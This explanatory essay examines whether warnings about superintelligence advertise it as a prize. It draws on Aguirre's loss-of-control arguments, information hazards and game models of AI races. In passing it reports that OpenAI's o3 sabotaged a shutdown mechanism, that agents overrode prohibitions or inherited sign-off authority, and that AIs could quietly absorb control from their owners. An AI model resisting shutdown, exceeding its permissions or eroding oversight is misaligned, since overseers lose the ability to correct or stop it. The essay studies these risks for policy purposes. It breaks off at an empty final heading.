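# Warning about AI without advertising a prize: risk messages that stress loss of control over strategic advantage

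## How a warning about AI can read as an advertisement

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Scientists, campaigners and public figures have warned in response that it could end in human extinction, and most of their warnings make two claims. The power claim is that advanced AI is achievable and would be immensely capable. The control claim is that nobody, including its builder, would control that capability. Together, the two claims give listeners a reason to stop development, but someone who takes in only the power claim has heard something close to a sales pitch, which is credible because it comes from people who want the product banned.

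Some advocates and some critics conclude that warnings should emphasize that no one would control a superintelligence that pursues its own goals, so no one would win the race to build it. Whether this wording can keep a warning from reading as an advertisement is an open question.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) finds the common shorthand "human-level AI" too vague, because it is unclear which humans and which tasks are meant. He prefers to require autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Superintelligence is further along the same scale. Aguirre imagines systems that work hundreds of times faster than people and could replace whole companies or nations.

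A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not hate anyone.

Loss of control is a situation in which no human or institution can correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Official definitions are similar, differing mainly in how final the loss has to be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is stricter. It requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

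Misalignment is one cause of loss of control, and the European code lists others, including deception and self-replication. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. A warning about loss of control therefore does not depend on an AI taking charge, although many listeners will imagine that.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Aguirre thinks the fear of a rival gaining one creates an arms race between states. The term implies that someone holds the advantage, but according to the control claim, no government or company would, because the system would obey nobody.

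Framing means choosing what a message puts first, what it leaves out and which words it uses, without changing the facts behind it.

### One warning, taken apart

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a fairly typical warning. The institute, a think tank that Aguirre directs, published it in October 2025, and it has since received more than 71,000 signatures. The statement itself is one sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. Most of the warning is in a short paragraph of context above that sentence. Together, the two passages contain five claims, some only implied.

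| Claim | Where it appears | How it could attract | How it could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable | Leading AI companies have superintelligence as their "stated goal" | Well-funded people think it will work | Hardly at all, taken alone |
| Soon | "in the coming decade" | A rival may get there first | Nobody has long to make it safe |
| Immensely powerful | It could "significantly outperform all humans" at nearly every cognitive task | Whoever has it could outdo every competitor | An enemy, or the system itself, could outdo everyone |
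| Not controllable | Concern about losses of control; no development until scientists agree that it can be controllable | A hard problem draws people who think they can solve it | The builder gets nothing usable |
| Harmful to everyone | "potential human extinction" | Hardly at all | The builder's own side suffers too |

The power claim is that AI is "achievable" and "immensely powerful", and "soon" makes it urgent. The control claim is that AI is "not controllable". If both are true, everyone is harmed. It is hard to make the control claim alarming without the power claim, because a program that nobody can switch off threatens everyone only if it is also very capable. If it can do very little, it is a nuisance. The power claim, however, can interest an investor or a defence ministry on its own.

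Two smaller features of the text also leave room for the wrong reading. Its list of concerns includes "national security risks", which an official could take to mean the risk that another country gets there first. The prohibition also allows work to resume if scientists come to agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public wants it, so a reader can come away thinking of superintelligence as a prize that is off limits for now. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), fits that reading when it quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence". His position is consistent with supporting a conditional ban, but it still makes superintelligence sound desirable.

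Other warnings are harder to read as advertisements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about powerful AI, and his co-author Nate Soares write that if any company or group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", in a passage that DT Next reproduces. They give no date and mention no benefit, and the builder dies with everyone else. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, calls this kind of contest a "suicide race", in which every side loses badly if anyone completes it. Yet even Yudkowsky and Soares have to use the word "superintelligence", which by definition implies that the technology would be powerful.

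### Attention hazards

The worry that a warning can help the wrong people predates the products of today's AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) provided terms for it in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause harm. One type is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even when the idea is already public.

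Someone who wants to do damage has countless ways to go about it and does not know which would work best. When defenders publicly concentrate on their worst weakness, they do part of that search for the attacker. In Bostrom's example, an adversary may learn from a debate about defence against viral attack that viruses are a more promising field than explosives or chemical weapons. The better the defenders choose their focus, the more useful their conclusions are to the attacker. Further discussion helps attackers even when the idea is already in print, because it makes the idea more salient.

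An investor or a ministry also has to search for a technology to bet on, and a warning that superintelligence would be more consequential than any other technology suggests an answer. This fits Bostrom's concept imperfectly. His adversary wants to cause harm, whereas someone who founds an AI company after reading a warning may sincerely want to prevent it. Bostrom does allow for harm without malice elsewhere in his typology, as when a rival for a job hurts your chances by knowing more. He also restricts information hazards to true information, so if superintelligence turns out to be unreachable, the power claim was never an information hazard in his sense, even if it attracted a great deal of money.

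Bostrom's typology also includes idea hazards and evocation hazards. An idea hazard arises when a general idea does harm even without a detailed plan. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. A warning that calls something "achievable" makes a similar claim, though it only asserts the possibility and doesn't demonstrate it. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented, as when a vivid account activates mental processes that dry prose would not. This is the category closest to framing. Better wording might remove an evocation hazard, but it is much less clear that it could remove an idea hazard, because the content itself does the harm.

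Silence may not solve the problem either. Bostrom writes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also accepts that studying existential risk in general could do more harm than good, though he writes that "one likes to believe" it does more good on balance.

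### The charge that warnings drew in builders

Some critics hold that AI has already had its attention hazard, because the people who feared superintelligence inspired others to build it by arguing that it was possible and would be supremely powerful. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes this charge most forcefully. Critics usually cite a post of 3 February 2023 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had got many people, himself included, interested in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Altman gave Yudkowsky this credit. Other records point to other motives. In an email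 to Elon Musk of 25 May 2015, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman said that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. He mentioned no particular warning. Musk told a jury in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

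### Three versions of the lesson

Some people conclude that if the charge is right often enough to worry about, advocates should try to make the claim about loss of control the part of a warning that an audience repeats or acts on. This can mean three quite different things in practice.

The most drastic version is to talk about systems that nobody can correct or switch off, but say nothing about what those systems might achieve. Hardly anyone defends this as a general rule, but Samin (2023), in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, comes close on some details. He warns that a technology described as dangerous "might sound attractive instead", and expects intelligence agencies to hear points about capability "ten times louder" than points about danger. One advocacy group had a web page predicting that bad actors would probably use AI to hack literally everything, shut down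 the internet and cause society to collapse. Samin thought that a security expert would reject the story and that the page could lead somebody to invest in AI for cyberattacks. He raised this with the group, which made some changes.

Leaving the claim that AI is powerful out of one page is a modest omission, but omission looks much weaker as a policy for a whole movement. A call to prohibit a technology has to name it and explain why an ordinary safety rule would not be enough, and that explanation is largely a claim about how powerful the technology is. The audience also hears this claim from other sources. Aguirre points out that the companies' leaders publicly describe AGI as a few years away, and that companies put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI. In 2015 an entrepreneur might have first met the idea in a warning, but an official today has very likely met it in a company's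 announcement, so an advocate who leaves it out conceals little and may seem evasive.

A milder version puts the claim about control before the claim about power. Aguirre's essay roughly does this, although he does not offer it as a rule for others. In the third paragraph of his summary he writes that if the race continues, the inevitable winner will be "AI itself", and he later says that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He also describes the prize openly, writing of companies that hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output and governments that privately compare AGI's military importance to that of nuclear weapons. He then argues that these motives are real but misguided. A careful reader will follow the argument in the intended order, but no ordering of paragraphs can stop a skimmer from picking out the $100 trillion figure.

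The remaining version is always to say both together, preferably so tightly that nobody can repeat half. The actor Stephen Fry manages it in the institute's press release when he says that superintelligence would be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Samin's main recommendation belongs here as well. He wants advocates who speak to governments to explain the risk of extinction itself, and not only misuse by criminals or terrorists. In a reply under his essay he says that governments regard AIs as powerful guns that can kill "but also spill out money". People with that picture will want to keep the guns away from bad actors. They have no reason to fear the guns going off by themselves unless somebody explains why they would. (He later added that he had changed his mind further, and that the essay no longer fully represents his views.)

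Saying both that such a system would be powerful and that nobody could control it has a drawback that the other two versions try to avoid, since the advocate repeats the power claim every time. It still seems the most defensible of the three, because it does not rely on the audience being ignorant or reading in order. But the audience has to believe the claim about control. An engineer who privately makes an exception for his own team will hear about something very powerful that he thinks he can have, so the advocate has to give him an argument for the control claim.

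## The claim that nobody would control a misaligned superintelligence

Aguirre tries to supply that argument in *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025. He builds on his earlier claim that AGI would absorb power, and expects this effect to grow as AI becomes more intelligent, more general and especially more autonomous. The first group to build a superintelligence would therefore not "control or possess it for long if at all", and would only have determined who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world. Aguirre recommends no policy in the paper. The institute's newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) describes his findings as correcting the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth.

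This claim is broader than the slogan that nobody controls a misaligned superintelligence, because Aguirre intends one of his three arguments to hold even if the system's goals match ours perfectly.

### What control would require

Aguirre defines meaningful human control by five properties. In plain terms, they are:

- comprehensibility: people can follow what the system is doing and why
- goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve
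- behavioural boundaries: they can rule out certain actions, and the system stays within those limits
- decision override: they can refuse or reverse a particular decision
- emergency shutdown: they can turn the whole system off.

A builder could keep some of these and lose others. For example, an off switch is of little use if nobody understands the system well enough to know when to press it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that human intervention in general requires enough information to recognize a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An organization might keep full authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

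Laws and standards are often less exact. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that requirements for "human oversight" risk codifying vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control. They mention the European Union's AI Act among the texts that use the term. An official could therefore sincerely believe that people will oversee a superintelligence even though those people would have none of Aguirre's five powers.

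Aguirre also separates control from alignment. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), he pointed out that parents are usually aligned with their children and try hard to keep them safe, but the children do not control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about everything and still do as they are told. He does not expect people to control a true superintelligence, so he thinks it probably needs to be aligned if we are to survive.

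### The argument from conflict

Aguirre's first argument is that control is inherently adversarial. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A system with a goal will usually achieve less of it if people can change the goal or switch the system off.
2. A sufficiently capable system will recognize this and act to prevent it, so controlling the system means winning a contest against it.
3. A superintelligence would be faster, more strategic and more capable than the people on the other side.
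4. People who are that badly outmatched will lose, whatever restrictions they started with.

The first step is an old idea, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom. It applies only if the agent treats its goal as settled, the goal does not depend on the welfare of whoever holds the veto, and the agent sees no corrective value in being overruled. Developers may be able to prevent the last condition, because an agent that took a human veto as evidence that it had misunderstood its task would have a reason to leave the veto in place.

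Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes corrigibility as both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, since a corrigible superintelligence "accepts constraints it could overcome". The paper leaves open the possibility that such a system would decide to accept them for its own reasons, for instance because human trust helps it to work among other agents and institutions, but offers no method for bringing this about.

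The second step needs more support than it usually gets. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating two theses that people tend to conflate. The first, that power would be useful for a wide range of goals, is much easier to believe than the second, that superintelligent agents will in fact pursue it. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a system that rationally attempts a takeover must also think it has a realistic chance of success. That condition restrains a weak system much more than a superintelligence, so it offers little reassurance about the case Aguirre has in mind.

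Critics can also attack the fourth step. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the imminent danger comes more from how much critical infrastructure a system controls than from how intelligent it is. Even a superintelligence that could talk people into anything would have to get through institutional and technical chokepoints before it gained decisive control. A persuaded employee cannot hand over a power grid if doing so requires three other approvals. But the paper acknowledges that these safeguards fail if an agent gets around them before anyone mounts countermeasures and then acts as soon as it has control. A superintelligence much faster than its opponents would presumably try to do this.

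### The argument from speed and depth

Aguirre thinks that humans would fail to control a superintelligence even if alignment succeeded and the system sincerely wanted to obey, because they would differ too much from it in speed, complexity and depth of thought.

He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her fast-growing company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, the equivalent of ten ordinary working weeks. As Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic explains in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff mean well but cannot wait for her, so they find ways around her and gradually transfer her authority to themselves.

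Aguirre gave a more extreme version on the podcast, in which he runs a thousand times faster than his supervisor. At that speed, waiting an hour for the supervisor's answer feels like about six weeks to him. If somebody tells him to invent a fusion reactor and he does not know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, he will probably decide for himself. The interactive site for his earlier essay has another comparison, in which a newborn AGI is loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week.

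Aguirre offers the slow-executive analogy as a reason to think that control of superintelligence is essentially unattainable. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive", but he also writes that it points to many problems people will need to tackle to make AI safe and reliable. Someone at an AI company can therefore accept the analogy and still treat it as a set of problems to research.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that the speed gap can work against an AI. If institutions impose mandatory waiting periods, a very efficient agent is slowed disproportionately, because it has less wasted time to absorb the delay. It also starts with only the knowledge of its era, and physical experiments limit how fast it can learn more. On this view, the executive may be slow, but the company cannot build a factory overnight if the bank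 requires her signature. This seems right as long as the bank keeps requiring it, but every delay makes the company less profitable than one whose bank does not.

This argument also doesn't establish that nobody wins, because people can benefit from something they don't control. Children of devoted, wealthy parents do well even though they can't command them, and the slow executive may still get rich. A builder who is confident of alignment could accept everything Aguirre says about speed and still press ahead, expecting the system to look after its creators. The argument shows that the builder would depend on the system's goodwill. To show that the builder gains nothing, an advocate also has to argue that this goodwill will be missing, which is why the word "misaligned" matters so much in the message.

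### The argument from competition

Aguirre also argues that even if a method of control existed, competitive races, economic pressure to delegate and the chance that systems will spread on their own would undermine its use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly describes how organizations may hand more decisions to AI as it becomes more effective, particularly in military settings, where commanders may fear falling behind a less hesitant enemy.

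The companies also want to sell autonomy. On the podcast, Aguirre called autonomy and control "almost antithetical" because an autonomous system can keep acting without human input, while control requires that input. A system that has to return for instructions works at human speed, and customers will prefer one that can work faster.

This is probably the easiest of Aguirre's arguments to believe, but it is also the most conditional, because people choose to race and to delegate and could choose otherwise. Aguirre accepts that there might in theory be a technical path to controlled superintelligence, using formally verified systems (software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification) and expanding capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. He therefore concludes only that nobody will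 control superintelligence on the present path. A government that hears this may decide to be the careful builder. Game models address the separate question of whether a careful builder can survive a race.

### Control that lasts for a while

Once somebody builds a superintelligence, there are broadly three possibilities: nobody ever controls it, its builder controls it indefinitely, or its builder controls it for a while and then loses control. Aguirre argues against indefinite control, but the words "for long if at all" leave room for temporary control, which complicates the message that no one wins.

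A temporary lead in AI could be very valuable. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses what states might compete for. If AI can do most or all labour, a country's economic strength will largely depend on how much computing power it can devote to running AI. In war, AI might provide advanced drone swarms or decisive cyber weapons, and a strong enough system could presumably upend nuclear deterrence. It isn't clear that all of this requires a superintelligence. A builder might gain a decisive strategic advantage from a system it still controls, use it to dominate every rival, and lose control only later, or stop before that happens. The claim that no one wins would then be false during the months that matter most to a defence ministry.

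Aguirre argues that those months would be few. He expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be much faster than people commonly assume, because even modestly superhuman systems would have several concrete ways to improve themselves. If he is right, a builder would have little time to enjoy the advantage or learn how to keep it.

Others expect a slower transition. A comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apparently by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a best guess of three to five years of progress in a single year once AI fully automates AI research, rather than ten or more years' worth or "godlike superintelligence". The commenter still regards this acceleration as the key challenge. Progress at that pace would weaken the loss-of-control message, because the leader would have a usable lead of several years over anyone who had not automated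 research, and its engineers would have longer to work on control.

The builder may also not notice losing control. As Mowshowitz points out, people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it have lost it. *A model of the final phase* predicts that AIs will take over more and more of the management and decision-making inside the companies that own them, without a revolt, until humans have no control left. *The Veto Variable* explains why a system might prefer this. The system can make itself less likely to be overruled without harming anyone, so even one that cares about human welfare could have reason to do it. Human authority would survive "intact in form and idle in force". The executives would still have their titles and perhaps their profits, and they might think a warning about machines turning on their makers had been wrong.

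A builder can also lose its advantage through theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has talked to security experts at major AI companies. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for a podcast, these experts assume that the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their companies and could steal what it wanted. But someone else would then have the system, which is an argument for better security and perhaps for building faster.

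The claim that nobody would keep control is therefore easier to defend than the claim that nobody would ever have it. The difference may not matter much to an audience that thinks in decades. But if the audience expects a war or an election next year, an advocate has to show either that the period of control would be very short or that the builder could not use it safely.

### Doubts about hostility and about the emphasis on control

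Many people in AI safety accept much of Aguirre's view. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports widespread agreement among safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world. Whether humans would go extinct as a result is more controversial.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses ideas from evolutionary biology and game theory to question the premise that AGI is likely to use power against human welfare. It notes that experts share this premise even when they give very different odds of catastrophe. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. The answer isn't obvious, because power in his sense includes things like money, which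 one party can acquire without everyone else losing theirs.

Even if a misaligned superintelligence traded with people or ignored them, its builder would not control it. But if it were harmless, losing control of it would matter much less, and a company might reasonably hope to profit from dealing with it. The claim that nobody would control it deters a builder only if the builder also believes that an uncontrolled system would do serious harm.

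In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) objects to the emphasis on control. He thinks the risk is real but comes from the power that ASI would confer and from lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He writes that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk as a result. This is a serious problem for a message built around loss of control, because it gives listeners who reject the rogue scenario nothing else to worry about. Nielsen also argues that much alignment work, however well intended, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, a developer who solved the control problem might make matters worse, a concern that belongs with warnings about the people who would hold the power.

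### Whether developers control the systems they have

Some developers have been optimistic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) states her position in the title of her chapter for a NATO series on human oversight in defence, *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*.

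The two camps also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Samin's December 2023 reply to an optimistic essay, objected to making sceptics prove that an existential risk exists when others were claiming that people could align a superintelligence. Aguirre also puts the burden on the builders. He wants them to provide clear answers and actionable plans for keeping their systems under meaningful human control, and compares this with the enormous efforts governments have made to control their most powerful weapons.

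Current AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, offer a partial test of this claim. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines a collection of their failures. Some were minor, as when a user asked an agent called Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen. Others were serious enough that police had to enter an apartment. In these cases, agents treated a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request to be weighed against others. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through an administrator or a second device. Companies often could only switch off a whole feature, as the design-software company Figma did with its Make Design tool.

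Controls outside the agent did work, which offers developers some encouragement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building on this with shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. It says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. That would cover override and shutdown, and part of what Aguirre means by boundaries, but it would not make a system comprehensible.

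The same collection includes a case where an outside control failed. Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, required two people to sign off on certain changes, but an agent inherited the authority that should have enforced the rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work well on agents, since nobody can roll back an irreversible action. Human oversight is also hard when many agents interact at superhuman speed, which is the slow executive's problem on a small scale. There is also some direct evidence of resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to turn it off. This result does not by itself show that the model had a lasting goal to protect, which the argument from conflict requires.

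All of these systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, so both sides have to extrapolate. Tom Reed (2026) interviewed the founder of Resolution, a new research nonprofit, for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 about the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence. The plans are broadly similar, and the founder thinks the combination could work, but according to the podcast's summary, nobody has a strong argument that it will. He also expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, success with today's agents would be weak evidence that the same methods will work after that shift.

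## When "no one wins" removes the reason to race

A government can accept that it would probably lose control of a superintelligence and still build one, because it expects a rival to do so anyway. Whether the "no one wins" message changes its decision depends on its other beliefs, especially about what the rival will do and whether a second competitor would make disaster more likely.

### Arms races and suicide races

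*The Hopium Wars*, an essay Tegmark posted in October 2024, contrasts a suicide race, which everyone loses, with an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. It argues against a strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and gain a clear, if temporary, military lead. Tegmark thinks this virtually guarantees that China will race too and that both sides will cut corners on safety. He expects the first AGI to be uncontrollable, whoever builds it, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

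A month later, an official US commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) called that a suicide race as well.

He thinks stopping can begin without a treaty. In replies to readers, he argues that the US and Chinese governments would each ban uncontrollable AGI at home because neither wants to disempower itself. Only then would they have a shared reason to impose the ban on everyone else. In the meantime, both could prosper from AI that people can control, which he calls tool AI. He thinks that if they are still racing, their leaders have not yet understood the payoffs.

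Several readers thought Tegmark's argument was missing a step. One pointed out that some leaders would accept a chance of uncontrolled AGI if the alternative were the other side taking over, and that either country could apply strict standards to consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its military. This reader thought the argument could work if each side trusted the other to apply its standards everywhere, or if it were common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) that AGI would very probably be uncontrollable. Another reader noted that even if the risk of an AI takeover is high, racing may be the United States' best option if it is confident that China will race regardless. That depends on how bad it would be for China to get a controllable AGI first.

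Two other readers disagreed about how much trust is necessary. One wrote that the two countries would pause if and only if each could confirm that the other was pausing, which is harder to check than with nuclear weapons. The other asked why they would need confirmation, since leaders who really believed that building superintelligence would kill them would stop whatever China did. The two readers seem to have had different leaders in mind. A leader who is certain of dying has nothing to gain from racing, but one who merely thinks it quite likely still wants to know what the other side is doing.

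Tegmark's readers also doubted that many leaders would ever be certain. One, who works on alignment, thinks there are decent plans for controlling AGI, so he says it is "not clearly a suicide race" and that the hope of AGI under human control will motivate many of the people involved. Another described developers who expect to build a dangerous system safely in a laboratory, study it there, and then decide whether to release it. Convincing them that AGI is more dangerous would only make them devote more resources to racing, unless they also came to believe that it would escape "their control in the lab". This is a serious problem for the loss-of-control message, because a developer who agrees that nobody could safely release the system might still want to be the first to have one to study.

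### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. They call this an internal critique because it uses the racers' own premises against them. An advocate worried about advertising a prize might instead try to say little about military power.

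War is the danger they discuss first. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. They see only three ways to avoid a significant risk of this:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win.
- The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely because it would need so much energy and construction.
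- The rival might think it could win the race itself, but that requires a contest so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Theft doesn't help either. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of its AI. They argue that if AI can provide a decisive military advantage, this danger is greater for two reasons. A system that can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. The technology would also probably have to improve extremely quickly to give one state a lead that nobody can match, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. Even a state that kept control would face a third danger, from the few people in charge of the system.

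Katzke and Futerman think that states deciding whether to race face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. A common argument for racing instead treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The table seems to swap the payoffs for the mixed outcomes, since the text implies 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. With the payoffs the text implies, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

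This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. A shorter public version, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), adds that the worse the consequences of a race, the more imperfection states can tolerate. But the standard for verification is low because of the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need better than even odds that its rival was holding back before doing the same.

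In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a state races rationally. The United States gives itself a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of disaster. If it abstains, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could change these numbers, and that people who want to win because cooperation is unlikely are confused about why cooperation is worth having. If verification cut the 20% to 5%, abstaining would become the safer choice. But an American official who doubts that anything could cut it that far isn't confused, and he will have learned from the paper that superintelligence would give its owner dominance over every other military.

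### How bad losing control has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate how much a state must fear losing control before a moratorium serves its own interests. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

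They imagine two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard. It is 0 when they are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and a state that loses the race safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the system. It uses the same scale as the prize, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
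- Technological uncertainty, σ, represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

The model assumes that a state that pauses can later build superintelligence without risk, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of extinction are often around 5%, but Roussel and colleagues point out that between 38% and 51.4% of researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. They also cite an earlier survey that found a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes.

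The four quantities determine which of four strategic worlds the states are in. In Safe Harmony, both fear losing control enough to pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they realize that this may ruin them. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The worlds depend heavily on C. Putting equal capabilities, W = 1 and σ = 0.1 into the paper's formulas gives these results:

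| Cost of losing control, C | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race | Race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Pause | Race |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause | Pause |

Tegmark's belief that each country would stop alone is true only in the bottom row. Most of his critics were describing the middle one.

A laggard is harder to persuade to pause. If Δ is 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and once C passes about 1.4, it should pause whatever its rival does. The laggard should keep racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. A warning that reaches both governments with equal force might therefore stop only the leader.

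The size of the prize also matters. If W falls to 0.7, so that a safe loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds for equally capable states drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A politician who thinks the winner takes everything must therefore fear losing control more before he will pause than one who thinks a safe loser keeps something. Donald Trump appears to think the winner takes everything. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period".

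Roussel and colleagues also find that certainty about being able to build superintelligence encourages racing. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds at W = 1 fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The finding suggests that the power claim can work against the rest of a warning, since an official who hears that superintelligence is definitely achievable has more reason to race. But the formulas don't fully support that interpretation, because one of the two states always wins, however high σ is. A higher σ only makes the winner more random, so a state gains less by skipping safety work.

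The "moratorium" in this model is also milder than the name suggests, because if both states pause, one of them still eventually gets superintelligence safely and collects the whole prize. The model therefore supports asking governments to proceed carefully more directly than it supports telling them that no one wins. The model also ends when somebody builds the first system, so it leaves out the possibility that a careless loser goes on to build its own.

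Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing expert letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that officials have heard about the risk, but not that any government thinks losing control would be even twice as bad as winning would be good, let alone nine times as bad. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

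### A worked example

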